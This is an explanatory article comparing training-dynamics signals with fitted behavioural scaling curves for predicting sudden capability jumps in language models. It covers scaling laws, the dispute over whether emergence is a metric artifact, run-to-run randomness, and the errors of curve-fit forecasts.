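# Predicting sudden capability jumps in AI models: training dynamics compared with behavioural scaling curves

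## What is a sudden capability jump, and what are the two ways to forecast one?

A capability jump is a large rise in what an AI model can do over a small change in training time, model scale or release date. Most known examples come from large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Some of these could do arithmetic at one model size but failed almost completely at smaller sizes. Researchers try to predict jumps in two ways. Some extrapolate from what models output, usually by fitting a curve to test scores. Others measure the training process: the record of errors, the copies of the model that developers save along the way, and the structures that form inside the network.

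### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. The error on a single token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*. If "sugar" follows "coffee with cream and", the surprisal is 0.69 for a model that gave "sugar" a one-in-two chance and 4.6 for a model that gave it one in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average surprisal over a large sample of text, which papers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

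Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved part-way through training. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can end differently. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, chance variation sorts models into separate clusters of behaviour near the point where an ability appears.

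After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they try tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

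### The scaling law

Loss is the part of the outcome that developers predict best. They use a scaling law, a formula with constants that they fit to finished training runs. In the notation of Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most common one is:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the five Greek letters are constants. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) popularised this form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They interpret ε as the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term ζ/p^ι is the loss added by the network's limited size, and η/d^κ is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

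Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is c = 6pd. For any fixed c there is a best split between a bigger network and more text, at the point where ιζ/p^ι equals κη/d^κ. Along those best splits, the loss above ε shrinks as a power of compute:

L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ))

If both exponents were one third, for example, ten times the compute would cut the loss above ε by about a third. The curve is smooth for any positive constants, so a scaling law for loss cannot contain a jump. Anyone who wants to predict a jump in ability must also know how ability relates to loss.

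Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was too big for its compute budget. They then spent the same compute on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, now commonly called *Chinchilla*, forecasts loss less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target grows. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to very small models, of 4 to 34 million parameters. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but no law was visible when they tried only four. Still, Biderman and colleagues describe loss prediction as routine, and good enough for laboratories to plan runs and notice early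 when one is going wrong. They regard predicting abilities as the open challenge.

### Three axes

A jump can appear during a single training run. Trott and a colleague tracked whether small models could distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Every model they tested began to do so around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and showed little sign of it before then.

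A sudden jump can also appear along scale, across a family of models that share a recipe and differ in size or compute. The present debate started with jumps of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", by way of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. When scores are plotted against scale, they stay near chance and then rise steeply. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

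CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. An ability could be missing from small models, present in large ones, and develop gradually in between. Critics have also argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates some of the jumps. But another of Wei and colleagues' cases, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, shows the practical problem for forecasters. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture and suggested training a different kind of network. Google later scaled the same broad kind of network as GPT-3 to 540 billion parameters, and the resulting model, PaLM, scored above chance, which nobody could have predicted from the flat part of the curve.

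The remaining axis is release date, with one point for each new frontier model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's figures this way and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times faster. Plotting test scores over several years requires a common scale, because old tests become too easy. A capabilities index provides this scale by combining many benchmarks into a single score, estimating model ability and test difficulty together. Anthropic's index for its own frontier models rose by about 13.6 points a year, according to a company statement that a commenter quotes under *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessors, but it was not a jump on this axis because it scored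 only about one point above the trend, within the error bars.

### Why a forecast on one axis does not carry over to another

A model halfway through a long training run generally performs worse than one that has finished a run half as long, even though both have seen the same amount of text. This is because developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the course of a run, and the model gains from the small adjustments at the end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that an influential 2020 scaling law, by Kaplan and others, had used losses from the middle of runs whose schedules stretched to 130 billion tokens. Those losses were higher than shorter, completed runs would have reached, so training on less text looked worse than it was. This error contributed to the law's poor guidance on how to use more compute. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute called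 for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each.

A model's partly trained checkpoints sometimes forecast its final behaviour better than smaller models do. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work on memorisation in which such checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorise.

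Turning a forecast about scale into a release date is harder still, because a new release seldom uses the same training recipe as the last. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, scored near chance while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above it. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody has run the expensive experiments needed to separate the two. A threshold in parameters or compute is therefore specific to a training recipe, and we can infer little from it about the ability in general. Forecasting from loss instead of scale only partly solves this problem. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even across architectures, provided that the pretraining data stays the same. But both the data and the reinforcement learning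 change between commercial releases. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the differences in capability.

### What each approach observes

A behavioural forecast uses the outputs of existing models to predict how a future model will perform. The forecaster collects scores from several models, plots them against size, compute or date, fits a curve and extends it to the future model. Anyone who can query the models, or who trusts published scores, can do this. However, the method requires a trend, and there is no trend to extend when all the scores are at chance level.

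A training-dynamics forecast uses measurements of the training process, or of the network's internals as it trains, to predict a jump. The evidence may be the loss record, the weights at successive checkpoints, or a component inside the network that forms before the ability that depends on it. Biderman and colleagues argue for this approach because a finished model is only one snapshot of the process that needs explaining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. An internal mechanism can also grow gradually while test scores stay flat, as happens in grokking, a delayed and abrupt rise in accuracy on unseen examples. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the weights of a leading commercial model,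 let alone its checkpoints, and even an insider has to know which structure to look for.

Two common kinds of evidence do not belong clearly to either approach. One is tests of saved checkpoints. Trott describes a study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who recorded the surprisal that small models assigned to text at each checkpoint. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies. They then came closest to the statistics of two-word sequences, then three, four and five. The study looked only at outputs, but repeating it would require the checkpoints as well as the finished model. When a checkpoint test gives early warning, the warning therefore depends on access to the training run, and looking inside the network may have added nothing.

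Pretraining loss is a behavioural measure because it is calculated entirely from output probabilities, but usually only the developer has it. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), while conceding that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Even published figures are not comparable across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better. Loss also does not identify which capabilities will appear. The same post quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68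 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

### Forecasts, nowcasts and retrospective detection

The timing of a prediction matters as much as its source. A forecast comes before the jump. A nowcast identifies the jump while it is happening, for instance when a developer tests each checkpoint as the run produces it. Retrospective detection finds the jump afterwards, in saved records. Cotra and Denain's analysis was retrospective, since they published it in November, nine months after the break they found. OpenAI had the figures and could have noticed the break much sooner.

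Researchers can easily mistake retrospective detection for forecasting, because a plot made afterwards may show an internal signal rising well before the test score. Barez and colleagues observe that in most such studies, the researchers first worked out the finished mechanism, derived a measurement from it, and then applied that measurement to earlier checkpoints. This establishes that a warning sign existed, but a forecaster would have had to identify the sign without knowing the outcome and show that it does not also appear in runs where the ability never develops.

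A real forecast is valuable for its lead time, the training time between the warning and the jump, because safeguards take time to build. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make biological or chemical weapons. If such an ability can appear after a little more training, a reassuring test of an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model. Tests can also take a long time to prepare. According to CSET, researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. A warning only days before the end of training would have left far too little time for such trials.

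## Are the jumps real, or made by scoring and chance?

In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic results, scores stay near zero for several model sizes and then rise sharply. Researchers have explained charts like this in three ways. The scoring rule may make a gradual improvement look steep. There may be a real threshold in training that a model must reach before it can do the task at all. Or chance may determine which training runs pick up the ability, so a chart with one run per size jumps where an unlucky run is followed by a lucky one. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same test, but each calls for a different kind of forecast.

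### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. An exact-match test, however, gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability:

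accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a perfect answer rises more than eightfold. Tests with few questions make the effect look even stronger. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model would produce about one perfect answer in a thousand, so it would usually score zero on a 200-question test. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true of real errors, but it still produces curves that look like the published ones.

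They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. By generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance under exact-match scoring.

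The researchers also checked a wider sample, using BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed a jump. Over 92% of the jumps in a list Wei had labelled by hand appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice grading, both of which are all-or-nothing. The researchers then deliberately produced a jump in image models, where nobody had reported one. Small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

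This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, and did so in the arithmetic case. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that scores on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and a test on the periodic table, still rise discontinuously when the metric changes. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench, which divides the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring models. Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence even though the last step is 70 points.

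Another objection is that a sudden jump in capability can matter even if a different metric would show smooth improvement. Windows on Theory's 2023 blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares models to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases steadily but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle increases sharply. For many purposes, clearing the hurdle is what matters. A long piece of reasoning can fail because of one wrong step, and partial credit does not make the conclusion usable. The smooth metric also requires someone to break the task into parts beforehand, and often nobody knows how to do that until a model or a person has solved it. Changing the metric therefore helps a forecaster only if they can convert the smooth quantity back into the one of interest.

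### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

That conversion is especially difficult for multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They followed the calculation of a score from beginning to end:

1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it out of everything the model could write.
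2. Exponentiate it to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options listed in the question. The result is the correct option's share.
4. For accuracy, award 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute at each stage of scoring, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Converting this to a probability did not change the ranking of the models. After that probability was divided by the total probability of all the listed answers, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting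 to accuracy reduced the share further.

The division weakens the link between the correct option's probability and the score because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. The correct option's share is 0.4, the largest, so the model scores 1. A larger model might give the correct option 0.04, one wrong option 0.05 and the other two 0.005 each. The correct option's probability has doubled and its share is still 0.4, but the model scores 0 because one wrong option has a larger share. Only a share above one half guarantees a correct answer.

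In the real data, the probabilities on correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased, but the relationship was loose. Among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over more questions does not solve this, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score, depending on how close each option's probability was to the correct option's. A forecaster would need to know the trend in probability for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues think that might be feasible, but they did not demonstrate it.

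Their result also weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use the Brier score as a smooth alternative to accuracy. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's shares and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so it has no cutoff. But it too is calculated after step 3, and it tracked compute no better than the share itself did, so a continuous metric can still be hard to forecast.

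### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some turning points remain under continuous metrics, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation for jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute, checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

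On eight of the twelve tests, including general-knowledge questions, reading comprehension and common-sense completion, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

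Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability on the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect a better ability to answer the questions. On a four-option test with the answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on "A" has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, even though it also ignores the questions. Only scores below 0.75 indicate knowledge of the answers, and models reached those only after crossing the threshold.

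They use the same reasoning against the 2023 paper, which showed that jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappear under the Brier score. They read its chart as showing that only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, so the smooth part of the curve would be an improvement among models that could not do the task. This reading depends on a guess about how the chart scaled its scores. Their answer to another study is more solid. That study found that the probability of correct options rises smoothly on BIG-Bench, but the probability of wrong options rose as well, and the two separated only late in training. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 results are consistent with this answer.

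The meaning of the threshold is less certain. To do well on MMLU, a model must pick the right answer and also match it to the right letter, a skill that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. A model might give a high probability to "Paris" as the capital of France and still not write "B", the letter for that option. Learning the exam format could therefore explain part of the turning point on MMLU. It cannot explain all of it, because Du and colleagues' reading-comprehension test used a similar format and improved from the start, while GSM8K has no lettered options and turned at about the same loss. Du and colleagues think the four tests with a threshold are harder. But they did not apply continuous metrics to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and the final answer must match exactly, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat part of that curve.

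Their definition of an emergent ability is a formula in two parts. Performance above chance is zero while the loss L is higher than a threshold η, and is f(L), which increases as L falls, once the loss is below η. With the amount of training text fixed, the scaling law for a model with N parameters reduces to L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting this equal to η gives the size at which the ability begins:

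N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A real threshold in loss therefore produces a real threshold in model size, whose position depends on the amount of training text. But the measured curves bend at the threshold and then climb steadily. If a chart shows only a few models of widely spaced sizes, the climb can look like a jump, even though no single small step in training brought most of the gain.

The bend is still a serious problem for forecasting. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All stayed close to guessing on the four hard tests. With only those models, a forecaster would have had a good loss curve but no way to find the value 2.2. That value also doesn't transfer to models with different training text or tokens.

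### Luck between training runs

A chart of scores against model size usually shows one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 200 times at each size, each time with a different random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

Every run failed at the smallest sizes. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average accuracy over all 200 runs rose much more gradually. So did the fraction of runs that succeeded, which the researchers defined as exceeding 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those successful runs.

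Charts that plot one run per model size hide this variation between seeds. In a second task, counting, one seed produced a curve with a dramatic breakthrough and another produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings. Each point on a single-run curve is a separate random draw, even if every size uses the same seed number, because the starting weights that number generates for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it generates for a large one.

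Such draws can easily look like a threshold. In a made-up example, the chance of success at four successive model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If many laboratories each train one model per size, about 54% of them will see failures followed by successes, with one clean jump. The jump will come at the second size for 15% of laboratories, the third for 23% and the fourth for 15%. Another 39% or so will see the ability appear and then vanish at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues found something like this in the counting task, where average accuracy fell over a range of widths and then recovered. The average fell only because the chance of success dropped, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

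Zhao and colleagues checked whether scoring had produced the two groups of runs by replacing exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously. The groups remained. Luck affects whether a run succeeds, but there are still thresholds in model size. No one-layer network, however wide, could count beyond its training length, and in the addition task a distinct group of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. A typical run succeeded only at a larger size, so a researcher with a single run per size would have overestimated the minimum.

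For a test closer to real language models, the researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. Pretraining it hundreds of times would have cost too much, so for each data mixture they made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they formed two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or better. A model three times larger reached that level consistently with 10% MMLU data. At 10%, the smaller model's copies also formed two groups when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The distribution of their general training loss had one smooth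 peak, so it did not show the split.

Guessing on a four-option test gives an average score of 25%, while a copy that doesn't produce a valid letter scores near zero. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from whether the copies answer in the required format, though copies well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The experiment shows that chance can determine whether a model learns the format of an exam. It is weaker evidence about the role of chance in learning a skill such as writing software. The 80 copies also share almost all their starting weights, so they can't be treated as independent pretraining runs.

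One of their own results also complicates the claim that the chance of success changes gradually. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions. Given "the dog that can swim will bark", a network that has learned English grammar moves "will" to the front, while a network with a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". When sentences that favour the grammatical rule reached 10% of one part of the training data, average accuracy over 80 seeds rose from near zero to about 80%, although some seeds kept the cruder rule. Because the average jumped, the chance of success changed abruptly here, as did the results of single runs.

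### Do most runs develop alike?

Loss curves and average scores are more consistent across full pretraining runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints released from the whole of training, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, accuracy developed similarly across seeds. Models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000 of 143,000. Only two runs finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models that had sudden spikes in loss.

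Training failed in general in those two runs, whereas the models in Zhao and colleagues' unsuccessful runs did well on ordinary examples of the task. The two runs' weight statistics departed from the usual path long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final scores reliably.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers on four broad tests where models of every size scored above chance. On harder tests, including ARC Challenge, all the models scored at chance level, so no seed showed an ability that others lacked. Zhao and colleagues deliberately studied models near the point where an ability first becomes learnable, where luck should matter most.

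Models with similar average scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models trained from different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 for the rest of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to the next token. These probabilities converged sharply early in training and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Agreement was higher for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

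*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) most directly challenges the impression that training is steady. It covers models of the same five sizes, again with ten seeds each, and reports that certain abilities appeared sharply and at random during pretraining, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task. This makes it hard to dismiss Zhao and colleagues' groups as a product of toy tasks or replaced layers. Benchmark averages can still be steady, because a broad test mixes many skills and one run's luck on any one skill mostly cancels out. A single run may therefore be enough to forecast broad scores, but not a specific ability near its threshold. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published the same experiment with hundreds of frontier-scale runs.

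### What each explanation asks of a forecaster

When scoring causes the jump, the forecaster should predict a smooth quantity, such as per-token accuracy, and then convert it to the task's success rate. The conversion magnifies errors. For a task of 100 tokens that must all be right, a per-token accuracy of 0.990 gives a success rate of 37%, and 0.995 gives 61%, so an error of half a percentage point in per-token accuracy becomes an error of 24 points in the success rate. On multiple-choice tests, the forecaster also has to predict how much probability the model gives the wrong options.

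If there is a real threshold, models that have not reached it will show no trend on any metric, so the forecaster has to find the threshold itself. The most reliable way is to have at least one model that has passed it, trained on comparable data. A scaling law can then estimate which smaller or cheaper models will also pass it, but the estimate is sensitive to the threshold's exact value. With α equal to one third in Du and colleagues' formula, reaching a threshold 0.4 above the irreducible loss requires a model about twice as large as reaching one 0.5 above it.

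When chance affects whether a model acquires an ability, the forecast should be a probability, estimated from repeated small runs. Suppose that one run in ten acquires the ability at a size that a laboratory can afford to repeat. Ten runs then have a 65% chance of including at least one success, and thirty runs have a 96% chance. Those rare successes are an early sign that the ability is within reach, and the success rates at several sizes give a curve to extend to larger models. The summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for general readers warns against using a single model to judge what a given size can do. For a developer who can afford only one full-scale run, even a correct forecast of 70% leaves the outcome uncertain, though measurements taken during the run may narrow the odds.

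## How well do curves fitted to test scores predict abrupt changes?

A curve fitted to the test scores of models trained with little compute often predicts the score of a model trained with much more to within a few percentage points, if some of the low-compute models can already do part of the task. If none of them can, many different curves fit the scores almost equally well, and forecasts have been wrong by as much as 88 percentage points.

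### Fitting scores directly to compute

The simplest procedure relates accuracy to compute in a single step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did it as follows:

1. Train models of many sizes on the same mixture of data, with 20 tokens of text per parameter.
2. Test each one, and rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.
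3. Discard any run that scored less than five points above chance.
4. Fit the constants A and α in −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the rescaled score and C is compute.
5. Insert the larger model's compute to get its predicted score.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if a model scores 10% and α is 0.2, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%.

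Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems on which Du and colleagues had found a threshold.

Step 3 makes the forecast much easier. The researchers discarded the weakest runs because their scores were noisy, but the formula could not have used a run at chance level anyway, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Every run left in the fit had already begun to improve. The result is therefore good evidence that a forecaster can extend a rise that is under way, over somewhat less than a factor of ten in compute, but not that the same method can find where a rise will begin. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy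 Metrics* (2026) gives the same condition for direct fits of this kind, which work when performance on the task is above chance.

### Why flat scores carry little information

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and that accuracy follows this curve:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.60/(1 + e^(−6(x − x₀)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and x₀ is the value of x at the midpoint of the rise. The score starts at 25%, the level expected from guessing, and levels off at 85%.

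| Compute, relative to the midpoint | True score | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 25.15% | 0.15 points |
| About one third (half a factor of ten below, in log terms) | 27.8% | 2.8 points |
| Equal | 55% | 30 points |
| About three times | 82.2% | 57.2 points |

A model that guesses on 1,000 questions gets a score with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or about 1.4 points. At one tenth of the midpoint's compute, the true gain over guessing is only about a ninth of that error. The test would need roughly 340,000 questions for this gain to equal two standard errors. At one third of the midpoint's compute, the gain is about two standard errors on the 1,000-question test, so a forecaster might just notice it. Increasing compute tenfold from there raises the score from 28% to 82%.

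Even a forecaster who notices the gain can't tell how large the jump will be or when it will come. Far below the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as 0.25 + 0.60·e^(6(x − x₀)), where lowering the ceiling has the same effect as moving the midpoint to a higher compute budget. A second curve that levels off at 55% instead of 85%, with its midpoint at 23% less compute, gives gains of 0.15 and 2.7 points at the two lowest budgets in the table. The 1,000-question test can't separate the two curves at those budgets, although the first ends 30 points higher. The steepness is also uncertain. If the 6 in the formula were a 3, a gain of 2.8 points would mean that the midpoint was at ten times the current compute instead of about three.

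Curves fitted to real models' scores have given forecasts that were too low and forecasts that were too high. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of getting more information out of weak models and uses ordinary curve fitting as the baseline. One test case was Delphi, a series of models from the open research project Marin. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations solved 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³, solved 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the models up to 10²⁰ operations gave a forecast for the largest model that was 13 points too low. Adding every model up to 10²², a tenth of the largest model's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, the forecast was 88 points too high. A curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted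 a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%.

### Predicting loss first, then the score

Loss keeps improving in models whose test scores are flat, so many forecasters work in two stages. They predict a larger model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues note that Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. Forecasters often use the model's loss on the test's correct answers rather than on text in general.

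Delphi shows how differently the two stages can perform. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, in a forecast registered in advance and made with 300 times less compute than the run itself. But Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations scored near chance on the tests, so Marin could not use them to learn how loss converts into accuracy. The team fitted that second curve to other developers' models instead.

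van Adrichem and colleagues tried the second stage on GSM8K both with and without outside models. With only the smaller Delphi models, the method predicted a score of about zero for every larger model and missed by 16 to 24 points. It had the same problem as the direct fit, since its second stage was still an S-curve drawn through a row of near-zero scores. Eleven outside models that had already passed the jump gave a well-fitted second curve. The forecasts were still poor when the loss had to be extrapolated a long way, because the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve. Small errors in loss became large errors in score.

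Suppose, for example, that accuracy follows an S-curve and rises from 10% to 90% while loss falls by 0.10. At the steepest point, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Errors can build up this way even when all the models score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues found that two-stage forecasts had errors about three times as large as those of direct forecasts. On ARC Challenge, a two-stage curve fit the smaller runs better than one of the direct curves did, but predicted the larger runs less accurately.

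The outside models also make the question easier, because the loss at which the ability appears is already known from them. Van Adrichem and colleagues call this unrealistic for a frontier run that goes beyond every public base model, since its developer has no such reference.

### Using public models from many families

A developer's own series may contain only a handful of models, but there are hundreds of public ones. They are hard to combine on one chart because some recipes get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by replacing compute with a measure of general ability:

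1. Collect the scores of 77 public base models, from 21 families, on eight standard benchmarks.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The three numbers that result for each model are its position on three ability dimensions.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts these three numbers into a score on the task of interest, using only the weaker models.
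4. Calculate the three numbers for a stronger model, and read its predicted score off the curve.

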